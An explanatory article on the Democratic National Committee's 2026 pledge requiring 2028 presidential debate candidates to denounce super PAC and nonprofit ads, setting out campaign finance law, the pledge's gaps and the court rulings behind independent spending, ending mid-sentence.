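# Why the DNC's 2028 debate pledge on outside ads cannot stop super PAC spending

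## How outside groups spend money in American primaries

In American elections, an outside group is any organisation that spends money on a race and is neither a candidate's campaign nor a party committee. Outside groups pay for a large share of political advertising and may spend as much as they can raise. On 23 November 2026 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party nationally, announced that it would require candidates in its debates for the 2028 presidential nomination to sign a pledge to denounce certain ads by these groups. The pledge does not bind the groups that pay for the ads.

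A presidential primary is the contest in which a party chooses its nominee for president. In the first half of the election year, each state holds a primary election or a caucus, which is a set of local party meetings. The results decide how many delegates each candidate has at the party's national convention, where the delegates choose the nominee. Candidates often start campaigning a year or more before anyone votes, and until then they compete mainly for money, attention and a respectable place in the polls.

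Debates matter most in those months, and the DNC decides how many there will be, when they take place and who may enter. It plans twelve for the coming race, five in 2027 and seven in 2028, according to Otterbein (2026), in *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups*. Candidates will also have to meet polling and fundraising requirements. The DNC has much less say over the ballot, which state law governs in most places, so a candidate it excludes from the debates can still run.

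### Campaign money and outside money

A candidate's own committee raises money under contribution limits that the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, adjusts for inflation in odd-numbered years. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), an individual may give a candidate $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 in all (Inside Political Law, 2025). In a presidential race, all the state primaries together count as one election, so a donor cannot give another $3,500 in each state. The next adjustment is due in early 2027, so the 2028 candidates will raise most of their money under a new and probably slightly higher limit.

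Campaigns must also report the name of anyone who gives more than $200, and they may not take money from the treasuries of corporations or unions. These rules make campaign funds slow to collect. A candidate needs 2,858 donors who each give the maximum to raise $10 million for a primary.

An outside group can take $10 million from one person, and it can raise and spend without limit as long as it stays independent of the candidates, because the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* and the rulings that followed treat such spending as protected speech. An independent expenditure is legally defined as spending on a message that urges the election or defeat of a named candidate, made without coordinating with any candidate or party. For example, a group called the SFA Fund ran ads urging Republicans to nominate Nikki Haley, the former UN ambassador, in the 2024 primary. The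 Wesleyan Media Project (2025), a research group that tracks political advertising, found that the SFA Fund spent $39.1 million on television between August 2023 and February 2024.

An outside group loses its freedom to spend without limit when it coordinates with a candidate's campaign. If a campaign manager asked a group to run a particular ad in Iowa next week, and the group agreed, the law would treat the cost of the ad as a contribution to the candidate, subject to the ordinary limits. The full legal test is more complicated, but in principle a group can spend $10 million praising a candidate as long as it doesn't let the candidate's staff direct the spending.

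Outside groups often have close ties to the campaigns they support. Candidates' allies or former staff run many of these groups, according to *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* (Massoglia 2025), published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Some groups share consultants with the campaigns, and some enlist the candidate to help them raise money. Recent FEC rulings have also allowed groups and campaigns to cooperate directly on canvassing and on getting supporters to the polls. Donald Trump's 2024 campaign left much of that work in the swing states to America PAC, a group run by the businessman Elon Musk, for which the FEC (2025) lists $173.7 million of independent expenditures. Kamala Harris's campaign relied heavily on a group of Democratic operatives. Spending can therefore be legally "independent" even when the people involved know one another well and the candidate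 welcomes the help.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and dark money

Most independent expenditures come from super PACs, which are political committees that make only independent expenditures. They may raise unlimited sums, including from corporations and unions, but they must report their donors to the FEC and may not give money to candidates. One super PAC, Never Back Down, supported Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, for the 2024 Republican nomination. It spent $34.0 million on television ads between April and December 2023, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, and had stopped running them before the first state voted.

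A hybrid PAC keeps two bank accounts. One takes unlimited money for independent expenditures, as a super PAC does, and the other takes limited money that the committee may give to candidates. Researchers often count hybrid PACs as super PACs, as Massoglia does.

Because gifts to outside groups have no limit, a few donors can supply much of the money. The 25 largest individual donors gave these groups at least $1.03 billion for the 2026 congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, a compilation of FEC filings. They gave an average of more than $41 million each, when the most they could give any one candidate was $7,000. Companies give too. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, counted $646 million of corporate political spending in the midterms by the middle of 2026, already 40 percent above the total for the 2024 presidential election. Cryptocurrency,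 online betting and technology companies led the increase, and super PACs with ties to the AI industry had spent more than $50 million by July (Fortune, 2026).

The other main kind of outside group is the 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may spend on elections as long as politics is not its main activity, and it generally does not have to name its donors publicly. One Nation, a 501(c)(4) with ties to Senate Republicans, spent $53.5 million on television ads in the 2024 Senate races. Democrats also use 501(c)(4)s, one of which paid for a $2 million campaign against Senator Susan Collins of Maine early in 2026, according to Axios' *The 2026 midterms spending explosion has begun* (2026).

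This kind of nonprofit can often keep its spending, as well as its donors, out of the FEC's records. If an ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "vote against", the sponsor generally has to report it only when it runs on television or radio within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Online ads that avoid those phrases are exempt regardless of when they run. In Wisconsin, One Nation ran 3,700 spots between 14 August 2024, the day after the state's primary, and 3 September, just before the 60-day period began. The spots cost nearly $4 million, and the Wesleyan Media Project found that One Nation reported none of this to the FEC as election spending.

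The gap is wide in a presidential primary. The DNC's first two debates are in June and July 2027, and the 30-day periods will not begin until shortly before the states vote. A nonprofit could run ads throughout the summer and autumn of 2027 praising one candidate's record or criticising another's, and the FEC might receive no report of the spending.

Dark money usually means election spending whose original donors the public cannot see. It includes ads that a 501(c)(4) nonprofit buys directly, but these are now the smaller part. Super PACs disclose their donors, but a listed donor may itself be a nonprofit that does not name its own. Last Best Place PAC, a super PAC, spent $29.3 million on television in Montana's 2024 Senate race, and its main donor was Majority Forward, a 501(c)(4). The super PAC's filing disclosed that gift but did not show who had given Majority Forward the money.

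Massoglia's figures show how far groups have moved towards this arrangement. Nonprofits and shell companies that kept their donors secret put at least $1.9 billion into the 2024 federal elections, up from $1 billion in 2020, and $1.3 billion of it went to super PACs. They reported about $43 million in direct spending to the FEC, down from a peak of $309 million in 2012. The largest source was Future Forward USA Action, a 501(c)(4) that backed Joe Biden and then Harris. It put more than $304 million into ads and into gifts to the super PAC that shares its name. The true total for all groups is certainly higher than $1.9 billion, because the count leaves out unreported radio ads, much of streaming television and payments to online influencers.

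Outside groups bought $900 million of ads on broadcast stations and national cable in the 2024 presidential race, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Groups that disclosed all their donors spent $234 million of this, and groups that disclosed none spent $88 million. The remaining $578 million came from groups, many of them super PACs, that filed donor lists but had accepted money from undisclosed sources. The pattern held in the next cycle. Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, found that the four super PACs closest to the parties' leaders in Congress raised $714.6 million between January 2025 and June 2026, more than a quarter of it from their own affiliated nonprofits.

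Secrecy about donors can also hide an ad's purpose. Building America's Future, a 501(c)(4) that reportedly received money from Musk, was working to elect Trump in 2024. It gave more than $35 million that year to super PACs that spent heavily on ads that looked friendly to Harris but falsely suggested that her campaign supported divisive policies. A voter or party official judging by the ads alone would have mistaken which candidate the sponsor favoured.

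### How much outside groups spend

The FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025) reports $4.4 billion in independent expenditures in the presidential and congressional races. Super PACs spent $2.7 billion of this, hybrid PACs $1.4 billion, and party committees, which are not outside groups, $177.5 million.

The presidential race took the largest share. Massoglia puts spending on it by super PACs, including hybrid PACs, at around $2 billion. The 109 people who filed reports as presidential candidates raised a total of $2.0 billion over the same two years, so candidates controlled about as much money as super PACs spent.

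Most of that $2 billion went to the general election, and much less went to the primary. Never Back Down, which backed DeSantis, and the SFA Fund, which backed Haley, together made $119.6 million in independent expenditures in the Republican primary, according to an OpenSecrets analysis that InDepthNH republished. Trump's main super PAC, Make America Great Again Inc., spent nearly $33.2 million attacking his Republican rivals. DeSantis and Haley both lost, so heavy outside support does not guarantee a nomination. These figures are also a poor guide to what Democrats should expect in 2028. Biden faced little opposition in the 2024 primaries, and an open contest with many serious candidates gives donors far more reason to spend.

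The FEC has not yet published a comparable summary for the 2026 midterms; it published the one for 2024 in April 2025. According to Semblen's count from the filings, the fullest available, outside groups spent $3.69 billion in 474 House and Senate races. That is more than the $3.33 billion that the candidates in those races reported raising through 22 October.

Other published totals measure different things. In mid-October, Political Wire's *Spending by Outside Groups Crosses $1 Billion* (2026) quoted a *Washington Post* finding that outside groups had spent over $1.2 billion on advertising in competitive congressional races. This lower figure covers only advertising in close races and leaves out the last three weeks of the campaign. The article also reported that outside groups were paying for more than half of all advertising in over 70 percent of those races. *How the 2026 Midterms Became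 a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a much larger total, taken from the tracking firm AdImpact, but its $12 billion covers all political advertisers, including candidates and parties.

Semblen also found that 68 percent of the outside money in 2026 was spent on opposing a candidate. In a general election, it is usually obvious who gains from an attack because there are only two serious contenders. In a primary with eight or ten candidates, an ad against the front-runner may help several rivals at once, and perhaps none of them asked for it or knows who paid for it.

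The DNC cannot match this money. It raised $683.6 million in 2023 and 2024, about a third of what super PACs spent on the presidential race alone, and it is subject to contribution limits. It also has no authority over outside groups, because they need nothing from the party and have no place on a debate stage to lose. It has authority only over the candidates, and Otterbein notes that super PACs could keep spending for a candidate who has disavowed them.

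## The DNC pledge of November 2026

The DNC's power to set conditions for its debates comes from its charter, which allows it to write "a code of fair campaign practices" for presidential campaigns. It published that code, the Presidential Primary Fair Campaign Practices Pledge, on 23 November 2026. Candidates must sign the pledge and follow it to enter any DNC-sanctioned debate. Its main terms are on the party's web page *2028 Democratic Primary Process*. If a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) nonprofit buys advertising that promotes a candidate or opposes one of the candidate's Democratic rivals, the candidate must denounce the group's spending.

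The DNC acknowledged on the same page that it has no legal authority to ban these groups, whose spending the First Amendment protects. Its chair, Ken Martin, called the pledge an "imperfect step forward" (Quarshie, 2026, *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*).

The pledge covers super PACs as well as "dark money" groups, though news reports differed on its scope. The DNC's definition includes any 501(c)(4) and any federal political committee that raises and spends money outside the federal contribution limits, however much it discloses. It also seems to include hybrid PACs, because one of their two accounts accepts unlimited gifts. Otterbein correctly reported that super PACs are covered, as did Schneid's *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* (2026). ABC News' *Democrats holding 12 debates in 2028 cycle, requiring candidates denounce 'dark money'* (2026)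 described a duty to denounce "dark money", from which a reader could conclude that a super PAC with a complete public list of donors was exempt. The party is partly responsible for the confusion, because the DNC's official announcement (2026) mentioned only "dark money spending".

A separate part of the pledge covers the Democratic Party's own money. Until a candidate has effectively won the nomination, the campaign may not enter a joint fundraising agreement with any party committee. Such an agreement lets a donor write one large cheque that the campaign and the party divide. The campaign also may not ask a state or local party to run ads for it. The DNC wants party committees to stay neutral while they help run the contest, and to save the money they will need against the Republicans.

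The remedy for party money is much tougher than the one for outside money. A campaign that asked a party committee for ads must repay the committee and prove it. If the campaign signed a joint fundraising agreement, it must end the agreement, and everyone who received money under it must refund the donors. For a super PAC's ad, the candidate only has to make a statement. The DNC has a reason for the difference, since a campaign has no part in buying an independent ad and has no money to return. But some earlier pledges made campaigns pay a charity when outside ads helped them, so a financial penalty was possible.

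### How the DNC arrived at the pledge

Progressive Democrats had asked for restrictions on outside money for years. In September 2022 and again in February 2023, the DNC refused to let its Resolutions Committee vote on a proposal about dark money in primaries, according to *DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money* (Moore, 2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that super PACs spent $1.35 billion on the 2022 midterms.

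In August 2025, Martin proposed his own resolution directing the DNC's reform committee to find "real, enforceable steps" to eliminate unlimited corporate and dark money from the 2028 presidential primary. The resolutions panel approved it unanimously, according to *ECU Celebrates DNC Move to Limit Corporate and Dark Money* (2025), by the campaign finance reform group End Citizens United. The DNC's members then passed it.

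The resolution did not explicitly mention super PACs, according to Sludge's *DNC Chair Moves to Confront Corporate and Dark Money in 2028 Primaries* (2025), and it left open how the party would treat a super PAC that names its donors when one of them is a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. As the 2024 figures show, most dark money now reaches elections by that route.

A task force gave Martin its recommendations in late June 2026, and the DNC announced the pledge in November, three weeks after the midterms. Moore calls it the first enforceable plan the DNC has released to curb outside money in its presidential primary. The pledge settles the question about super PACs by covering all of them. In other ways it does not go as far as Martin's resolution, which committed the party to "eliminating" unlimited corporate and dark money, whereas the pledge requires candidates to denounce some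 of it. The resolution also named corporate money in particular, but the pledge does not cover ads that a corporation buys in its own name. The resolution recognised that a full solution would need action by Congress, including a constitutional amendment to overturn rulings such as *Citizens United*.

### From complaint to exclusion

After a candidate signs the pledge, the campaign names one person to send complaints to the DNC and receive them. Only campaigns whose candidates have signed may complain. A voter, journalist or watchdog group that spots a super PAC's ad would have to persuade one of those campaigns to report it.

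Rival campaigns have good reason to report an ad that promotes a competitor, since only that competitor has to respond. They have less reason to report a super PAC's attack ad, because all of the target's Democratic opponents must denounce the spending, including the one who reported it. The target will probably be the one to complain, but a target who has not signed the pledge cannot.

Complaints can cover ads that ran before a candidate entered the race. A super PAC might spend the spring of 2027 promoting a governor who has not yet declared. Once the governor launches a campaign and a rival reports the ads, the governor must denounce them. Without this provision, a group could run its most useful ads early, when few voters know the candidates, and stop when the campaign launched.

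The DNC next decides whether the spending falls under the pledge. Some cases will be easy, such as a television ad that urges people to vote for a named candidate. Others will depend on what counts as promoting someone's candidacy. If a 501(c)(4) runs ads in New Hampshire in July 2027 that praise a senator's record on drug prices and never mention the election, the senator's rivals will call them campaign ads and the senator's staff will probably disagree. Because the pledge does not depend on phrases such as "vote for", the DNC could apply it to spending that federal disclosure rules do not cover.

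Before the qualifying period for each debate, the DNC will notify the campaigns that must respond to upheld complaints and give each a standard denunciation statement to complete. It has promised clear deadlines for complaints but has not yet set them. A complaint that misses the deadline for one debate counts towards the next. A group that starts its ads just after a deadline can therefore help a candidate through at least one debate before any denunciation is due.

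A candidate has to denounce each organisation only once. If the same group then runs more ads, even on a larger scale or against a different rival, the candidate does not have to denounce it again. The DNC will post every complaint, its status and any denunciations on a public tracker.

Moore reports that a candidate who misses the deadline cannot take part in the debates until they comply, while ABC News describes the penalty as exclusion from the next scheduled debate. The two accounts are consistent because the DNC will check compliance before each debate, so an excluded candidate can return for the following one by completing the statement. The television networks and other media partners that host the debates will announce who has qualified.

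Outside spending does not breach the pledge, because candidates cannot control it. A candidate who always completes the statement on time can benefit from any amount of this spending without missing a debate. The penalty also ends with the last debate, which the DNC plans to hold in March 2028, though it may change the schedule. States normally keep voting until June, so under that schedule a candidate who refused to denounce a super PAC in April would have no debate to miss.

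### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge requires denunciation only of television, radio, digital, billboard or mail ads that a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) pays for and that promote or oppose a candidate in the Democratic presidential primary.

The pledge covers only two kinds of organisation. Moore writes that it leaves out limited liability companies (LLCs), trade associations, labour unions and corporations, all of which can legally buy independent ads. Trade associations, which are 501(c)(6) organisations, generally do not have to name their donors publicly either. A company that wanted to help a candidate without attracting attention could therefore give to its trade association instead of a 501(c)(4). The association could run the same ad, and the candidate would not have to denounce it. The same is true if a union pays for ads from its treasury, but if the union gave that money to a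 super PAC, the candidate would have to denounce the super PAC.

An LLC is easy to set up, and its name need not reveal who owns it. But the FEC can treat an organisation as a political committee if its main purpose is to influence federal elections. An LLC that did nothing except buy campaign ads with unlimited donations could then count as a super PAC, and the pledge would cover it. An established company with other business runs less risk of this. The definition also leaves out individuals, so a billionaire could buy the ads personally.

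The pledge covers a super PAC that names all its donors but exempts a trade association that names none. It also treats a 501(c)(4) that a few donors created for one election the same as a long-standing advocacy group with many members. If the Sierra Club, an environmental 501(c)(4), paid for digital ads supporting a candidate because of their climate policy, and a rival complained, the candidate would have to denounce that spending to stay in the debates.

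Any group, including a super PAC, can avoid the pledge by spending on something other than the listed kinds of advertising. Text messages, robocalls and door-to-door canvassing are exempt. A Democratic operative who has worked on super PACs in presidential races said the focus on advertising was significant because some groups now do much more than run ads (Greenwood, 2026, *What the DNC's 'Fair Campaign Practices' Pledge Means for Super PACs*). The operative cited Never Back Down, the super PAC that supported Ron DeSantis in the 2024 Republican primary. It ran a large canvassing operation in Iowa and hosted events in early-voting states at which DeSantis appeared as a "special guest".

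A Democratic version of Never Back Down could do all of this in 2028 without anyone having to denounce it, as long as it left advertising to someone else. The exemption for canvassing is especially useful because recent FEC rulings allow campaigns and outside groups to cooperate on it directly, so a campaign could help plan the work while the super PAC paid for it. Canvassing cannot replace all of a super PAC's television ads, since it reaches fewer people and takes months to organise. But in a small early-voting state such as New Hampshire, where a few thousand votes can change who stays in the race, it may be the better use of the money.

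It is less clear how the pledge applies to payments to online influencers. A group that pays a popular podcaster to praise a candidate has bought something very like a digital ad, but the audience and the rival campaigns that would have to report it may not recognize it as one.

The pledge also exempts ads that attack Republicans without backing a particular Democrat, because they do not promote or oppose anyone in the Democratic primary. This is sensible, since the party has no reason to discourage attacks on its opponents, but such ads can also help a Democratic candidate. For example, a super PAC could run a month of ads in South Carolina about the harm that a Republican policy has done to hospitals while one Democratic candidate is campaigning mainly on hospitals. Even without showing that candidate, the ads would make the candidate's main issue more prominent, and the pledge would not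 cover the spending.

The pledge applies only to the primary. The DNC states that outside groups may raise money and build their operations throughout the primary to prepare for the general election. A super PAC could therefore use 2027 to collect donations, hire staff and buy voter data for use against the Republican nominee. If its founders were close to one of the Democratic candidates, donors would understand whom they were helping. The exemption is hard to avoid, because the nominee will want these groups' help in the autumn of 2028 and they cannot be ready if they start that summer.

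The pledge also does not cover House and Senate primaries, although some Democrats in Congress and DNC members have asked for rules there. Moore notes that special interest groups spent tens of millions of dollars in Democratic congressional primaries in 2026, often through committees whose names did not indicate who was behind them. A donor who wanted influence over the party could keep spending in those races, and a few million dollars has much more effect in a House primary than in a presidential one.

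### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, ten Democrats, Candidates A to J, are running for president, and all have signed the pledge. A super PAC has raised $20 million and plans to spend it first on promoting Candidate A and then on attacking Candidate B, who leads the polls.

In August 2027 the super PAC spends $12 million on television ads about Candidate A's record as governor. Another campaign reports the ads, and the DNC upholds the complaint. Only Candidate A has to respond, because the ads promote no one else. Candidate A's campaign completes the DNC's standard statement before the deadline, and Candidate A takes part in the next debate.

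In November the super PAC spends its remaining $8 million on ads attacking Candidate B, whose campaign complains. The DNC agrees that the ads oppose Candidate B, so all nine of Candidate B's opponents have a duty to denounce the super PAC. Candidate A has already done so and has no further duty. The other eight must each complete a statement, including any who dislike the ads and think the super PAC is also working against their own campaigns.

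| Ads | Cost | Candidates who must have denounced the group | New denunciations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Candidate A | $12 million | A | 1 |
| Attacking Candidate B | $8 million | A and C to J | 8 |
| Total | $20 million | | 9 |

The nine denunciations did not affect the super PAC's budget, and it spent the full $20 million. Candidate A gained $12 million of favourable advertising, saw the front-runner attacked and kept a place in the debates. To raise $12 million for the primary campaign, Candidate A would have needed 3,429 donors each giving the current maximum.

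The number of denunciations also doesn't depend on how much the super PAC spends. If it had spent $200,000 on the same two sets of ads, the candidates would still have had to issue nine denunciations. If it had spent the whole $20 million promoting Candidate A, they would have had to issue only one.

Now suppose the super PAC's donors give it another $5 million in January 2028, just before the first states vote, and it uses the money to attack Candidate C. The pledge requires all nine of Candidate C's opponents to denounce the group, but eight already have, so only Candidate B still has to. Once Candidate B does, all ten candidates have denounced the super PAC. It can then spend without limit for or against any of them until the end of the primary, and the pledge will require nothing more from anyone.

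A candidate who refuses to denounce an attack ends up worse off than the one the super PAC set out to help. If Candidate D thinks the attack on Candidate B was fair and declines to denounce it, the DNC will keep Candidate D out of the debates, even if Candidate D has never met anyone from the super PAC. Candidate A, who benefited most from the attack, has complied in full.

### What supporters expect from it

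The pledge had support from several parts of the Democratic Party. The DNC's *WTAS* (2026), a collection of endorsements, includes statements from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, on the party's left, and from the more moderate Representative Jason Crow. Sanders called the pledge "a major step forward in ending our corrupt campaign finance system" and asked the party to extend it to House and Senate races. Warren hoped that candidates would "not just take this pledge, but embrace it". Crow argued that it "increases transparency" and "roots out dark money". Tiffany Muller, the president of End Citizens United, was glad that the DNC was "discouraging the use of dark money groups and super PACs".

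In these statements, supporters argue mainly that the pledge will discourage outside spending and give voters more information about it. Sanders went further and spoke of "ending Super PAC influence" at the presidential level. The pledge cannot do that, because a super PAC can keep running ads after every candidate has denounced it. The leaders of the Congressional Progressive Caucus's political committee were more careful, calling the pledge a first step and stressing that Congress must ban super PACs by law.

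The argument that public denunciations discourage donors is stronger than the invented example may suggest, because many donors hope to be on good terms with the next president as well as to see their ads on the air. Someone who gives a super PAC $5 million partly for that reason would not want the candidate to denounce the group. Candidates have helped super PACs by letting donors know that they welcomed the support. Otterbein recalls that Barack Obama's team openly promoted one in the 2012 campaign. A candidate who had just denounced a super PAC would find it awkward to praise the group at a dinner for its donors, even though the terms on the DNC's website do not forbid this.

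The pledge may also make some kinds of indirect cooperation harder, such as redboxing. A campaign that redboxes posts its preferred messages and target audiences on a public web page, often inside a red box, so that a super PAC can follow them without private contact. The operative who spoke to Greenwood doubted that campaigns could keep doing this as they have. A campaign that denounced a group while posting instructions for it would look ridiculous, and rivals would point this out. Without good instructions, a super PAC might waste more money on the wrong voters or message. But the same operative saw "not a chance" that the pledge would take super PACs out of the primary altogether.

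The standard statement weakens the deterrent. If a candidate chose to condemn a super PAC in their own words, and gave something up by doing so, its donors might believe that the candidate wanted them to stop. Under the pledge, every candidate who wants to debate has to complete the same form, whether they hate the spending or are counting on it. Donors know this, so they can treat the denunciation as a formality and keep giving. Rahmanan (2026) implies this in *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook*, observing that candidates can meet the requirement and still benefit from money they condemn.

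Some candidates will find the pledge harder to sign than others. Rahmanan points out that those who already oppose super PACs can comply without changing their position, and names Gavin Newsom, Pete Buttigieg and Josh Shapiro as possible candidates for whom outside support could be awkward. If a group run by former aides spent $30 million helping one of them, opponents could cite those ties to question whether the candidate's denunciation was sincere. Giving rivals and reporters a promise to hold candidates to may be the pledge's most useful effect, but it would still depend on embarrassment, which some candidates feel less than others.

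Jaime Harrison, a former DNC chair, similarly argued that the debate rules would "level the playing field". A candidate who is alone in rejecting super PAC help risks looking naive. The pledge solves that problem by requiring all the candidates to make the same statement, but it does not equalize outside spending. In the invented example, Candidate A and Candidate J each denounced the super PAC once, but only Candidate A had $12 million of ads.

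The claim about transparency is partly true. The public tracker will collect in one place information that voters would otherwise have to find in FEC filings and news reports, and it will name some groups whose ads never appear in those filings. A voter who sees an unfamiliar name at the end of an ad could look it up and learn that a rival campaign had complained about it. Muller complained that special interests had swayed elections "without voters knowing who is paying for it". The tracker will identify who is paying only by the group's name, because the pledge does not require a 501(c)(4) to reveal its donors and the DNC has no way to find out who they are.

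The list of denunciations could even mislead voters. In the example, it would show one denunciation each for nine candidates and none for Candidate B. A voter who looked only at that list could not tell Candidate A from the eight who received no promotion, and might think Candidate B was the one who had failed to speak out. Anyone who reads the complaints should see the difference, but how many voters will read them depends on how the DNC designs the tracker. Showing the cost of the ads and the candidate they promoted in each entry would help a great deal.

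Outside organisations may do some of this work. Our Revolution (2026), a progressive group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 campaign, has promised to track publicly which candidates speak out and which stay silent when super PACs spend on their behalf. Because candidates who stay silent can lose a place in a debate, most will probably make the statements the DNC asks for, and a list of those statements alone would show little difference between candidates. Our Revolution could learn more from what candidates do when the pledge doesn't require a statement, for example whether they condemn a trade association's ads, or object to a super PAC's second campaign after denouncing its first.

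## The court rulings that protect independent spending

The DNC settled for denunciations because neither Congress nor a state legislature can cap outside groups' independent election spending. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and since 1976 the Supreme Court has treated caps on independent spending as such laws. The amendment restricts only government, so the DNC, as a private body, may set conditions for its own debates that Congress could not enact.

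### Contributions and expenditures

Congress wrote the modern limits in 1974, after the Watergate scandal exposed apparent bargains between donors and the White House. In one, President Richard Nixon told his aides to have dairy producers reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before he announced higher price supports for milk, as Justice Elena Kagan recounted in her dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The 1974 law let one person give a candidate up to $1,000 per election and spend up to $1,000 a year on independent messages about a named candidate.

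In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court upheld the limit on contributions but struck down the limit on spending. It reasoned that a contribution is mainly a gesture of support, which a donor can still make with $1,000, while a limit on spending restricts the speech itself, because reaching a large audience costs money. The justices noted that the $1,000 spending cap would have made it a crime to buy a quarter-page advertisement about a candidate in a big-city newspaper.

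The Court held that preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, justified capping gifts to candidates, since a large gift can be made in exchange for a favor. It thought the danger much smaller when the spender has arranged nothing with the candidate. Independent ads may come at the wrong time or make the wrong argument, so they are worth less to a candidate than cash, and without prior contact the candidate is less likely to have promised something in return. The law's defenders had also wanted to make the influence of rich and poor more equal, but the Court rejected that aim as "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

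The DNC tried to defend a similar cap in the 1980s. Presidential nominees who accepted public money for the general election could not also raise private money, and the law made it a crime for a political committee to spend more than $1,000 independently on their behalf. The National Conservative Political Action Committee (NCPAC) planned to spend heavily on re-electing Ronald Reagan in 1984, so the DNC sued for a declaration that the cap was valid, and the FEC brought its own suit. In *FEC v. NCPAC* (1985), the Court ruled that the DNC had no right to sue and that the cap was unconstitutional. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, conceded that a president might reward such a group with official favours, but called this only a hypothetical possibility when the group had not arranged its spending with the candidate in advance. He also saw nothing corrupt in a politician changing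 position because a group's ads had persuaded the public.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) arose from a hostile film about Hillary Clinton that Citizens United, a conservative 501(c)(4), wanted to offer on cable television during the 2008 Democratic primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using treasury funds for independent expenditures or for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. Five justices struck down both bans. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the government may not silence a speaker for being a corporation, and that independent expenditures do not give rise to corruption or its appearance.

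The ruling left in place the ban on corporations giving money directly to federal candidates. Eight of the nine justices also upheld the rules that require sponsors of election ads to disclose their identities and funders. Donors to 501(c)(4)s can therefore stay anonymous largely because of gaps in the statutes and FEC rules, which Congress could close.

### From spending money to giving it

After *Citizens United*, a person or company could spend unlimited amounts on independent ads, but a group that collected money for such ads still could not accept more than $5,000 a year from each donor. SpeechNow.org, a group of individuals, wanted to pool their money for these ads. According to the FEC, it planned to take nothing from corporations, and some of its supporters wanted to give more than the limit.

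The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled unanimously for the group on 26 March 2010, two months after *Citizens United*. The judges reasoned that if independent expenditures cannot corrupt, then "contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures cannot corrupt" either, as the FEC quotes the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down Caps on Contributions to Independent Expenditure Committees* (2010) includes a passage in which they stressed that the limits on direct gifts to candidates still stood.

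The government chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, and the Court has never reviewed it. Attorney General Eric Holder told Congress that the decision would affect only a small subset of federally regulated contributions. It made possible the groups that reporters soon began to call super PACs, and that summer the FEC allowed them to accept unlimited money from corporations and unions too.

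The four rulings together make one argument:

1. Reaching voters costs money, so a cap on spending for political speech is a cap on the speech.
2. Government may limit campaign money only to prevent corruption or the appearance of it.
3. Spending that nobody has arranged with a candidate does not corrupt the candidate, in a presidential race or any other.
4. Corporations and unions have the same right to spend as individuals.
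5. Government therefore cannot cap independent expenditures, whoever makes them.
6. If the spending cannot corrupt, a gift to a group that does nothing else cannot corrupt.
7. Government therefore cannot cap gifts to super PACs.

### Whether independent spending can buy gratitude

Dissenting justices have mostly attacked the claim that spending is harmless if nobody arranged it with the candidate. A senator who wins after a stranger spends $10 million on helpful ads will probably know who paid for them. Even if neither of them ever mentions a deal, the senator may want to repay the favour or get the same help in six years.

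Justice Byron White thought in *Buckley* that it made little sense to limit what a person may give a candidate while letting the same person spend any amount on the candidate's behalf. Justice Thurgood Marshall had voted with the majority on that question in 1976 but had changed his mind by *NCPAC*. He thought it unrealistic to expect a campaign not to reward massive help given in the only way the law allowed.

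In *Citizens United*, Justice John Paul Stevens relied on testimony, given in an earlier case, about how members of Congress learned which groups had paid for ads that helped them. He argued that selling access and selling a vote differ only in degree. He also cited a recent West Virginia case in which a coal executive spent about $3 million, nearly all of it independently of the campaign, to help elect a judge to the court that would hear his company's appeal. The judge then voted for the company. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the judge should have stepped aside because the risk of bias was too great.

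Kennedy had written the *Caperton* opinion seven months before *Citizens United*. He answered that it required a judge to withdraw from a case but did not allow anyone to limit the executive's spending. The distinction works reasonably well for judges, who can leave a case to their colleagues, but a president cannot step aside from every decision that affects a large donor.

The majority replies more broadly that gratitude is not corruption. In *NRSC v. FEC* the Supreme Court repeated that supporters naturally seek access to the politicians they help, and that voters can expect politicians to respond to the people who elected them. On this view, only "a direct exchange of an official act for money" counts as corruption, and bribery laws already punish that. When influence and corruption are hard to tell apart, the Court prefers to err on the side of protecting speech. The argument has some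 merit, because a newspaper that endorses a candidate and a union that sends out a thousand volunteers also earn gratitude, and few people would want government to limit endorsements or volunteering.

The factual half of the argument has held up less well than the other half. In 1976 the justices could suppose that independent ads would often be clumsy and might even harm the candidate. They had not seen a super PAC run by a candidate's former staff, with a budget larger than the campaign's. But the present majority can protect independent spending even if it helps candidates, because it relies on a narrow definition of corruption. More evidence that politicians feel grateful to donors would not meet that definition.

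### What *NRSC v. FEC* changed

The Court has not always defined corruption so narrowly. In 2001 it upheld limits on what a party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, partly because it worried about donors' "undue influence" on officeholders. The National Republican Senatorial Committee and JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, challenged those limits in 2022. On 30 June 2026 six justices struck them down and overruled the 2001 decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion relied on three remaining safeguards: limits on gifts to candidates, rules against earmarking a gift to a party for a particular candidate, and public disclosure. The DNC had joined the case to defend the limits on coordinated spending.

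In the 2024 presidential race, a national party could spend $32.4 million in coordination with its nominee. It can now spend any amount, and Kagan argued that this makes the party "an alternative checking account" for the campaign. She worked out how much one donor could put into that account. A joint fundraising committee can include the candidate, the national party and fifty state parties, and the donor can write it a single cheque:

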